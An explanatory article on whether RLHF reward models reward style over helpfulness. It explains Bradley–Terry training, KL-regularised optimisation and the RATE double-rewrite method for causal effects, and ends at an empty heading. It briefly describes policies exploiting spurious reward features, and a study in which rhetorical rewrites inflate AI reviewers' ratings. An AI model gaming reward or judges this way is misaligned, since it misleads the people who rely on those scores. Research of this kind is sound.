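# Do Reward Models Favour Style over Helpfulness?

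## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for it to favour style?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because training requires scoring far more responses than people could read. In the wider method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will choose, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

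People choose between whole answers, which differ in length, layout and tone as well as in whether their content is right. If the answers people chose tended to be longer or more confident, a reward model can fit their choices partly by rewarding length and confidence. A language model trained on those scores would then learn to write longer, more confident answers, whether or not people want them.

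### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which one a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 hired contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts. The labels were noisy, since any two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

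The network usually starts out as a language model. Developers remove the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and put in a small layer that turns the state at the end of the response into one number. Training then fits those numbers to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For responses A and B to the same prompt:

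P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 69%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and the update widens the gap a little. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the update pushes the scores the other way a little more than twice as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict labellers' choices fairly well.

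The label doesn't record why the labeller chose A. The reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, including features the labeller never thought about.

A reward model's scores are only meaningful relative to its scores for other responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the model still predicts the same preferences. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for legal advice therefore doesn't show which is the better answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. OpenAI's team had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT's reward model by hand, and set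 it so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

### What the score does to a language model

The language model whose responses the reward model scores is called the policy. The simplest way to apply a reward model to it is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, so the highest-scoring response is chosen whether its lead is small or large.

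Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It raises the probability of responses that score well and lowers the probability of the rest, usually with a brake, because a reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it learned from. The brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Training maximises

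average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the price of moving away. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026. The policy that maximises the expression has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In words: take the probability that the reference policy gives to response y on prompt x, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. (The rescaling cancels any amount added to every response to the same prompt, so the missing zero point does no harm here.)

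The exponential deserves a worked case. Suppose two answers have the same content, the reference policy writes them equally often, and one of them earns 0.2 more because it has headings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.2 corresponds to labellers choosing the version with headings 55% of the time, which is barely a preference. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes that version e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. With β at 0.05 the figure is 98%. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the numbers overstate what happens in practice, but the direction is right: a slight and perhaps perfectly reasonable taste in the data can turn into a near-rule in the output. (Over-optimisation, where pushing for more reward stops improving true quality or lowers it, is a further problem.)

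So the size of the gaps between rewards matters in reinforcement learning, as well as which reward is higher. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. They would have the same accuracy at picking the preferred response, which is what most benchmarks report.

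Some developers skip the separate reward model and use DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy. The trained policy defines an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Because DPO learns from the same kind of pairs as a reward model, the question about style applies to it too.

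### Where learned rewards are still in use

Much current training needs no learned reward. If a program can run the code or compare the final answer with a known one, developers can reward correctness directly, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers trained no reward model because every prompt in the training set could be checked automatically.

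Advice, explanation and conversation can't be checked this way. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured what a learned reward adds on such tasks. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying the prompts and the reward separately. Training on chat prompts scored by a reward model and on mathematics prompts scored by an automatic checker gave similar results on the MATH500 test, 79.2% and 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation that corrects for length, the same two runs scored 61.2% and 29.9%. Some of that difference comes from the prompts, but with the training prompts fixed to one set of web questions, replacing the checker with the reward model raised the score from 35.1% to 47.8%.

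The reward model may have merely trained the policy to write in a way that scores well with the judge, which was itself a language model. Yin and colleagues checked this on a second conversation test, Arena-Hard, using a version that discounts length and formatting. The run with chat prompts and a reward model still led, by 77.0% to 62.8%. Length and formatting are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though tone and confidence could still account for part of it.

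Two training recipes published in 2026 also separate tasks whose answers can be checked from tasks whose answers can't. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses an off-the-shelf reward model to score open-ended quality and subtracts a penalty that rises with length. It leaves out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response had met every constraint. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also builds a length control into the reward for uncheckable tasks. Both teams evidently expected the uncorrected reward to favour long responses too strongly.

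Step 3.5 Flash gets that reward from a different kind of model, which compares each response with a fixed reference response. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which map their internal state straight to a number, from generative ones, which write their verdict as text, often after reasoning. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if prompted with instructions for judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer variant that uses a rubric to split quality into explicit criteria, has a language model assess each one, and combines the results into a single score.

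Sources disagree about which kind judges better. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says that judges that reason before answering are more accurate and that scalar models are often weak on unfamiliar data, whereas Lambert's book says that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. Both could be right about different judges and different tests. Here, "reward model" means the kind that gives each response a score, and "judge" means a language model that writes out a verdict.

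### Style, substance and three different claims

Someone might ask how many days February had in 1900. A plain, correct answer would be "28. A century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400, and 1900 doesn't." A polished but wrong answer might praise the question, state in bold that the month had 29 days, and argue in tidy bullet points that 1900 was a leap year because it divides by four.

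The praise, bold type, bullets and confident tone are style, meaning how a response is expressed. Substance is whether the content is correct, relevant and sufficient for the request. The two are harder to separate than the example suggests. In an appendix to his book, Lambert defends style against the charge that RLHF is "just style transfer", arguing that how information is presented is closely tied to what the information is. Elsewhere, the book compares two replies to a user panicking about a presentation due the next day. One is brusque, and the other is warm and suggests a single practice run and then rest. Most people would call the warm reply more helpful, partly for its slightly better advice and partly for its warmth.

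So a reward for style is not automatically a fault. The problem is rewarding spurious attributes, which are properties that correlate with quality in the data but don't make a response better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) models the learned reward as a weighted sum of causal attributes, spurious attributes and products of the two. In the true reward, every weight that involves a spurious attribute is zero. Lamparth and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an attribute is spurious if expected true quality doesn't vary with it when the prompt and all the other attributes under study are held fixed.

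Whether we judge that a reward model favours style can depend on the prompts. Extra length is padding in an answer about February, but it may be what the user wants after asking "explain this contract to me clause by clause". A label such as "length bias" doesn't show this difference, or that people use the label for three separate claims.

The weakest is a **correlation claim**: responses with more of some attribute tend to get higher rewards. Anyone with a set of scored responses can check it, but it establishes very little about what the reward model responds to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which negative responses happen to contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos will then score positive responses higher on average, even if it is insensitive to sentiment. Differences between prompts can also mislead, because the zero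 point of the score can shift from one prompt to the next. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that rewards correlated with the writing styles of particular language models. The association accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4–16% for individual models. This correlation can't show whether rewards depend on a language model's style or on whatever else that model does well.

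A **causal claim** is stronger: it means that changing only this attribute of a response changes the reward. The attribute's causal effect is the average change in reward. To measure it, a researcher needs pairs of responses that differ in one respect. These are hard to make, since a language model told to alter the sentiment of a text will often correct its spelling too. An attribute can correlate with reward without affecting it, as in the example of the typos. The reverse is also possible. If the longest answers in a dataset are also the worst, a reward model that favours length may show no overall correlation between length and reward.

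Most critics of reward models have an **excess claim** in mind: the reward for an attribute exceeds what the attribute is worth to the user, or is large enough to outweigh correctness. Reward scores alone can't establish the first of these, which also requires an outside standard of worth. Human preferences can provide one, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts preference rates into score differences. Suppose that adding bullet points to the correct answer about February raises its score by 0.5. If people who see both versions pick the bulleted one 62% of the time, the formula gives a difference of 0.5, so the reward is not excessive. If they split evenly, the whole 0.5 is excess. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gathered this type of evidence, with three human judgements on each of 100 pairs for every attribute they tested.

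Whether a reward model lets style outweigh correctness is a separate question from whether people like bullet points. If the model takes off 2 points for the wrong number of days, the correct plain answer easily beats the polished one, despite the 0.5 for bullets. If it takes off only 0.3, the wrong answer wins, even if 0.5 is a reasonable bonus for the formatting. Testing for this requires pairs in which the answer with the mistake is known. RM-Bench, one of the two benchmarks in *RightDiff* (2026), takes this approach, using deliberately planted errors and restyled responses.

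Human votes are also an imperfect measure of helpfulness. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people evaluating them quickly. A rater who skims may pick a padded answer that would annoy a user with a real decision to make. A reward model could therefore match human votes perfectly and still score long answers too highly.

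## How can the effect of a single attribute on the reward be measured?

No dataset directly shows how a response's reward would change if only one attribute changed. A dataset may contain a gloomy film review, for example, but nobody has written a cheerful version that is otherwise identical. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference: only one of the possible outcomes is observed for each case.

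A language model can write the missing version, though not perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* treats ideal counterfactual texts as unobtainable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. Reber and colleagues also use rewrites, but their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), rewrites every response a second time to correct for the rewrites' faults.

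### What RATE estimates

RATE starts from a fixed set of prompts x and responses y. Each response has a label W, which is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Attributes that come in degrees, such as length, need a cut-off.

Given those labels and a reward model r, the obvious approach is to subtract one average from the other:

naive estimate = (mean reward where W = 1) − (mean reward where W = 0)

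This measures only how strongly the attribute correlates with the reward. Collecting more responses of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it remains just as misleading about the attribute's effect.

For the causal claim, write Y(1) for a response with the attribute and Y(0) for the same response without it, identical in topic, grammar, tone and everything else. These two texts are a counterfactual pair. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in their rewards:

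ATE = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))]

Here E stands for the average over prompts and responses. Taking the same average over only part of the dataset gives two narrower quantities:

ATT = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The names come from medicine, where the "treated" are the patients who took the drug. If the attribute is helpfulness, the ATT (average treatment effect on the treated) is the average reward that helpful responses would lose if they became unhelpful. The ATU (average treatment effect on the untreated) is the average reward that unhelpful responses would gain if they became helpful. The ATE (average treatment effect) is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group.

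Reber and colleagues found that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially, and there is no reason to expect them to match. Bullet points might raise the reward a good deal in the recipes and packing lists that already have them, but not at all in a letter of condolence. The ATU is probably the better guide to how much reward a policy would gain by starting to use an attribute, because it measures the effect on responses that currently lack it.

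### Rewriting once, then twice

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, rewrite each response into the opposite state. For sentiment, the prompt asked it to make the response positive or negative and change nothing else. If Re(y, w) is the rewrite of y with the attribute set to w, the single-rewrite estimate averages these differences:

- where W = 1: r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0))
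- where W = 0: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, y)

That would be enough if the rewriter followed the instruction, but GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, whichever attribute the prompt named. Unrequested edits like this are off-target changes. Someone reading the rewrites can easily see whether the sentiment has flipped, but small changes to grammar or tone are harder to catch.

Rewards can be used to check whether a rewrite changes only sentiment. If it does, rewriting a response from positive to negative and back should restore its original reward. Reber and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and scored the results with the reward model ArmoRM. The twice-rewritten responses had a different distribution of rewards from the originals, so the rewriter must have changed something besides sentiment.

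A single rewrite therefore compares an untouched original with an edited text, and counts the value of the editing as part of the attribute's effect. Nobody can measure that error and subtract it, because doing so would take the perfect counterfactual that the rewrite stands in for. RATE compares two edited texts instead:

- where W = 1: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))
- where W = 0: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

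Neither line contains the original response. Averaging the differences where W = 1 estimates the ATT, and averaging them where W = 0 estimates the ATU. The average of these two estimates, weighted by group size, estimates the ATE.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for positive sentiment and 0.5 for clean spelling, and a negative review with typos scores 0. The dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and only the positive ones have typos. The rewriter always fixes typos.

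| | Positive originals | Negative originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | positive, typos: 0.3 | negative, clean: 0.5 |
| Rewritten once | negative, clean: 0.5 | positive, clean: 0.8 |
| Rewritten twice | positive, clean: 0.8 | negative, clean: 0.5 |
| Single-rewrite difference | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Double-rewrite difference | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

The naive estimate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which suggests that making a review positive lowers its reward. The single-rewrite estimate is the average of −0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.05, or almost no effect. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.3 in both groups, which is the true value.

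The single rewrite fails here because tidying raises the reward of one group more than the other. If tidying adds b₁ to the average reward of responses with the attribute and b₀ to that of responses without it, and p is the share of responses with the attribute, then the single-rewrite ATE is off by (1 − p)·b₀ − p·b₁. In the example, this is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If both groups had had equally many typos, the errors would have cancelled in the ATE, but the ATT and ATU would still have been off by 0.5 in opposite directions.

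Something similar happens with real text from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One answer said that wrapping things in foil will "keep them form heating" in the sun, and ArmoRM gave it 0.079. GPT-4o's longer version, which corrected "form" to "from", scored 0.095. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, it kept the correct spelling and scored 0.104. Being longer therefore appears to raise this answer's score by 0.017 under the single rewrite, which compares the longer version with the original, but to lower it by 0.009 under the double rewrite, which compares the longer version with the shortened one.

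Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers with their scores. The single-rewrite differences for these answers average 0.019, and the double-rewrite differences average 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure how much length affects ArmoRM's scores, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from comparing edited text with unedited text.

### Why the errors cancel

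Double rewriting works perfectly in the example because the rewriter always makes the same correction, but the proof relies on a weaker assumption. It describes a response with three variables: W is the target attribute; Z represents features the rewriter never changes, such as topic and language; and ξ (the Greek letter xi) represents features the rewriter may change, such as spelling and sentence structure.

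The first assumption is that rewrite errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each rewrite draws a new value of ξ at random, from the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute. For example, GPT-4o may fix typos in only some rewrites, provided it fixes them as often when making text cheerful as when making it gloomy.

The second assumption is additivity. The reward must split into one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ:

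r = r₁(x, W, Z) + r₂(x, ξ)

This means that a typo costs the same number of points in a positive review as in a negative one.

Now take a response that has the attribute. The first rewrite removes it and draws a value ξ′. The second rewrite restores it and draws another value, ξ″. The double-rewrite difference is

[r₁(x, 1, Z) + r₂(x, ξ″)] − [r₁(x, 0, Z) + r₂(x, ξ′)]

The terms r₂(x, ξ″) and r₂(x, ξ′) may well differ for any one response, but they have the same average because ξ″ and ξ′ come from the same distribution, so they cancel over many responses. This leaves r₁(x, 1, Z) − r₁(x, 0, Z), which is also the difference within a perfect counterfactual pair, where ξ is the same on both sides and r₂ cancels exactly. A symmetric argument applies to responses without the attribute.

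If these assumptions hold, the rewards are bounded and the responses are a random sample, then the estimates are right on average and their random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. Reber and colleagues claim only that the theorem shows imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer under some conditions. We can't tell from the theorem whether GPT-4o and a particular reward model meet those conditions.

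### Tests with planted correlations

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues introduced misleading correlations into real text data. These correlations strongly affected the naive and single-rewrite estimates, while RATE recovered the causal effects.

One test paired typos with film reviews that start with a vowel. A review's first letter shouldn't affect its reward, so a sound method should find an effect near zero. The naive comparison mixes the effect of the vowel with that of the typos. A single rewrite can have the same problem, because a rewriter that changes the opening will probably correct the spelling too. A double rewrite compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter, so the typos are gone from both and don't distort the estimate.

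Another test measured the effect of length on a score that should not depend on it. Instead of a reward model, the researchers used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. The classifier is very accurate, so they assumed that making a review longer would hardly change its score. They then built eleven datasets, each with more than 9,000 film reviews, varying the share of long reviews among the positive and negative ones. In the first dataset, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. By the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

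The last dataset contains no long negative reviews or short positive ones, so comparing long reviews with short ones is the same as comparing positive reviews with negative ones. The naive estimate therefore showed a large effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. Regression could not separate the effect of length from that of sentiment in this dataset, but RATE can, because rewriting creates the missing combinations.

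The last test used helpfulness, an attribute that should have a real effect on the reward. The data came from HelpSteer, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using samples of 5,148 responses, the researchers estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward while gradually raising the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. At first the two were unrelated, and by the end every complex response was helpful and every simple one unhelpful. The true effect of helpfulness isn't known, but it should be positive and shouldn't depend on which responses are in the sample.

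The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's varied less. So even a single rewrite removed most of the distortion in this dataset.

These results are good evidence that correlations in the data don't distort RATE's estimates, but much weaker evidence for the assumption about direction. Suppose GPT-4o adds useful facts whenever it makes a response more helpful or longer. In the HelpSteer test, this would shift the estimate by roughly the same amount at every level of correlation, so the line would still look flat. In the length test, the added facts would make no difference, because a sentiment classifier, unlike a reward model, doesn't reward facts.

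### Errors that only one version has

Double rewriting removes errors that both versions share. If rewriting errors change the reward by e₁ on average when the rewriter adds the attribute and by e₀ when it removes it, the RATE estimate equals the true effect plus e₁ − e₀. In the worked example, the correction was the same in both directions, so this difference was zero.

Length is the most worrying case because it is hard to make an answer longer without saying more, or shorter without leaving something out. Suppose length alone raises the reward by 0.1 and the facts that come with it raise it by 0.4. If lengthening always adds the facts and shortening always removes them, RATE's estimate of the effect of length will be 0.5, and someone could easily conclude that padding is being rewarded when most of the effect comes from the added information.

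The size of the error depends on how much of the new material survives the shortening. One ELI5 answer, a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version explained the items and scored 0.174. The shortened version still had explanations, including a comparison with hard drives that the original lacked, and scored 0.163. The single-rewrite difference is 0.040 and the double-rewrite difference is 0.010. Some of the explanations appeared in both rewrites, so their effect on the score partly cancelled. A rewriter that cut more would have produced a larger measured length effect from the same reward model.

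It is also debatable whether those explanations are an error. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* defines a counterfactual so that changing one attribute can cause others to change. Under that definition, the information that naturally comes with a longer answer is part of the effect of length. RATE's definition holds everything else fixed, which is better for testing whether a reward model rewards style. But an instruction to write a longer answer may produce a counterfactual closer to the first definition.

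Sentiment has a similar problem, because reversing the tone of a factual statement can make it false. One response in HH-RLHF listed what a degree in criminal justice was "able to" do for a graduate. The negative version changed this to "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the response positive again raised the reward to 0.109, so the double-rewrite difference is 0.070, slightly larger than the single-rewrite difference of 0.068. The second rewrite doesn't remove this problem, because only the negative version was false. Part of the gap is presumably a penalty for a bad answer, but we can't tell how much.

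One precaution is to report the effects of adding and removing an attribute separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates its own explanations of what a reward model favours, without being given a list of attributes. It tests each explanation by adding the behaviour and by removing it, and reports the change in reward for each. A large gap between the two changes may mean that the edits altered different things, or that the behaviour affects the reward more in some responses than in others.

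The additivity assumption can fail too. In the film review example, this would happen if clean spelling added 0.5 to the reward for a positive review but only 0.1 for a negative one. Positive sentiment would still add 0.3 among reviews with typos, but it would add 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 among clean ones. Half of the original reviews have typos, so the true ATE would be the average, 0.5. The RATE estimate would be 0.7, because all the reviews have clean spelling by the time RATE compares them.

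That answer may still be useful. RATE measures the effect of sentiment in text that a language model has tidied up, and a language model also writes the responses that a reward model scores during training. For someone worried about training, 0.7 could therefore be the more relevant number, but it would be a poor guide to how the reward model treats human writing.

### Which attribute did the instruction change?

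The attribute doesn't apply to some texts. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, and the assistant asked whether the user wanted them "always the same size" or "perfectly square". This question has no sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A reward model would correctly score this lower for being strange, but RATE would record the penalty as an effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by eye and recommend using only datasets where the attribute applies to every text.

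Even where rewriting a response to change one attribute does work, the wording of the instruction determines what the attribute is. An instruction to make a response "more helpful" doesn't specify what helpfulness involves, so that depends on the model doing the rewriting. An instruction to make it more helpful by "providing additional relevant information or clarification" makes helpfulness largely a matter of content. The two instructions produce different rewrites, and there is no reason to expect their effects on the reward to be equal. An estimate of "the effect of helpfulness" is therefore an estimate of the effect of a particular instruction as carried out by a particular model.

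Reber and colleagues developed their instructions by trial and error, revising them after reading the rewrites. When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added a line telling it not to. Models with safety training tended not to make a response less helpful when instructed to. The researchers also didn't give the rewriter the user's prompt. This is probably harmless for sentiment, but it is a real weakness for helpfulness, because it is hard to judge what would help without knowing what the user asked.

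The method is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. It also extends to a judge that compares two responses directly. The judge compares the two rewritten versions, and the average of its preferences replaces the average difference in reward.

### Rewriting in opposite directions

Another way to separate an attribute's effect from the effects of rewriting is to rewrite the same original in opposite directions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two language models rewrote each paper along six dimensions of rhetoric, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. For example, one version might announce the paper's contributions prominently, while its counterpart worked them into the narrative. Five other model setups then reviewed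 the papers and gave each an overall rating. These reviewers are judges in the sense used here, since they write out an assessment, but the measurement problem is the same as for reward models.

For three of the six dimensions, average ratings under the standard reviewing prompt rose whether the rewrite increased or decreased the attribute. Making the contributions more prominent raised the rating by 0.16 points, and making them less prominent raised it by 0.05. More formal technical language added 0.13, and plainer language 0.03. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax added 0.04, and simpler wording 0.003. Under a stricter prompt, the pattern disappeared for vocabulary and syntax but remained for the other two dimensions. The obvious explanation is that something about the rewriting itself raised the ratings.

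The averages are too uncertain to prove this. The 95% interval for less prominent contributions runs from −0.02 to +0.13, and the one for plainer language from −0.03 to +0.10. Some individual reviewers show larger changes. With the stricter prompt and rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 mini raised its ratings by 0.35 when the contributions became more prominent and by 0.36 when they became less so. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly did the opposite. With the standard prompt and rewrites by GPT-5.5, it lowered its ratings by 0.38 when the contributions became more prominent and by 0.30 when they became less so. It therefore looks mostly wrong to conclude that GPT-5 mini rewards prominent contributions or that Sonnet 5 penalises them, though testing only the effect of making contributions more prominent would have suggested both.

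Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. A paper with an unusually low first rating probably got it partly by chance, so its next rating will tend to be higher even if the paper hasn't improved. When Li and colleagues rewrote papers to emphasise the evidence, those with initial AI ratings of 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, and those rated 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Li and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean and the limits of the rating scale may account for part of this pattern.

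Regression to the mean can't easily explain an average rise across all 120 papers. It appears when researchers pick cases because of an extreme first score. Li and colleagues chose their papers by human reviewers' ratings, taking 20 from each of six bands, before the AI rated them. So bad luck for some papers in the first AI review should roughly balance good luck for others.

Even a little imprecision matters with effects this small. Most combinations of reviewer and prompt produced only one review of each original, and every rewrite of a paper is compared with that same review. If the originals happened to score slightly too low overall, all twelve kinds of rewrite would seem to help. The same pattern in three dimensions is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each dimension had its own baseline.

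Subtracting the change in rating in one direction from the change in the other avoids the difficulty, because it cancels the original's rating and any effect that both rewrites share. For prominent contributions under the standard prompt, the difference is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11 points.

This design has an advantage over RATE because both texts have been rewritten exactly once. RATE compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice, and its proof assumes that the second pass is no different from the first. If the second pass adds more polish, the ATT will be too high and the ATU too low by the same amount, though these errors cancel in the ATE if the dataset is balanced.

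The opposing rewrites can produce unrealistic text. A film review that is already scathing can only become more negative, and the rewriter may push it to an extreme that nobody would write. RATE switches the attribute to its opposite in each text, so every rewrite has a real change to make. Neither design corrects errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If making a paper more formal also makes it more precise, and making it plainer also makes it vaguer, the difference in reward will include the effect of precision, no matter how many times the paper is rewritten.

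## How do sentiment, complexity and length change the reward?

Longer, more complex and more helpful answers tend to get higher rewards, but this advantage is much smaller under RATE. Sentiment, by contrast, has a larger effect under RATE than in a simple comparison of positive and negative responses. Reber and colleagues found this pattern in three open reward models, FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, which were among the top performers on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often reward models pick the better of two responses.

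The researchers tested the models on IMDB film reviews, ELI5 answers and HelpSteer responses, and ran further sentiment tests on HH-RLHF. Because each model scores on its own scale, they reported effects as Cohen's d, which divides a difference in average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### How much of the length bias is in the data?

The result for length is the most surprising, since length bias is probably the best-known complaint about reward models. Reber and colleagues conclude that this bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. An ELI5 answer is often long because its writer had more to explain, so the naive estimate of length's effect includes any reward for the extra explanation.

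In one example, GPT-4o lengthened an answer about why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. The longer version had nearly 120 words, most of them padding, and scored 0.127 with ArmoRM. When GPT-4o cut it to fewer than 60 words, the score rose to 0.138.

This evidence isn't enough to dismiss length bias. In this example, RATE compares answers that differ in length by a factor of about two, but naturally long and short answers can differ by far more. A reward model could give no extra reward for one more sentence and still give an essay a higher reward than a paragraph. *One Bias After Another* also still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models, so the results for these three may not hold for others.

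Comparing FsfairX with OffsetBias shows why the choice of estimate matters to developers. NCSOFT designed OffsetBias to correct several supposed biases of FsfairX, including length. The naive estimates suggest that the correction succeeded, but RATE's estimates suggest a smaller improvement. They also suggest that OffsetBias may penalise complexity, an unintended effect. A plausible explanation is that long answers also tend to be complex, so a model that learns to penalise length can easily learn to penalise complexity as well.

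### Individual rewrites scored by ArmoRM

Reber and colleagues also print small random samples of their rewrites, along with ArmoRM's score for each. The table gives the average difference in reward between versions with and without the attribute.

| Attribute | Dataset | Responses | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | HH-RLHF | 10 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Positive sentiment | IMDB | 8 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
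| Complexity | HelpSteer | 10 | −0.001 | 0.006 |
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer | 8 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Length | ELI5 | 8 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Starting with a vowel | IMDB | 10 | −0.004 | 0.001 |

These samples are too small for reliable averages, and the double-rewrite figure for length is barely larger than the one for starting with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. The samples are more useful for seeing what the rewriter changed to produce each figure.

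Sentiment in HH-RLHF has the largest double-rewrite effect in the table, but two of the ten responses account for about three-fifths of it. One is the answer about a criminal justice degree, which became false when GPT-4o made it negative. The other recommends bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup, yet it is labelled as negative. A more cheerful version scored only 0.002 higher than the original. The next rewrite called the soup a "disappointing example", and the score halved from 0.102 to 0.051.

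The other responses labelled negative are also mostly neutral. Making them cheerful changed the score by less than 0.002 in five cases out of six. The sixth score rose by 0.031, but tone probably had little to do with it, because the original asked what the user meant by "task rabbit" and the cheerful version explained the service. In this sample, ArmoRM lowers the score for gloomy rewrites more than it raises it for cheerful ones. Some of that penalty is deserved because the rewrite changed the meaning, for example by turning vegetables that are "popular choices" into "unpopular choices".

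This may also be why the naive estimate for sentiment is smaller than RATE's. The naive method compares cheerful replies with neutral ones labelled negative. RATE compares cheerful replies with replies that GPT-4o has made properly negative, so the difference in sentiment is bigger.

Helpfulness has the opposite problem, with the largest effect in the table under the single rewrite and one of the smallest under the double rewrite. One HelpSteer response summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o could not recover the deleted summary and wrote a polite request for more details, which scored 0.040. The single-rewrite difference is therefore 0.117 (0.164 − 0.047), and the double-rewrite difference is −0.007 (0.040 − 0.047).

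The proof behind RATE assumes that the second rewrite restores the attribute. Here it restored a helpful manner but none of the helpful content. Where a rewrite has deleted the content, the single-rewrite figure is probably closer to the truth, despite its other faults. So RATE's low estimates for helpfulness may partly reflect lost information, and misleading correlations in the data can't explain the whole gap between the naive and causal estimates.

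### One-word answers

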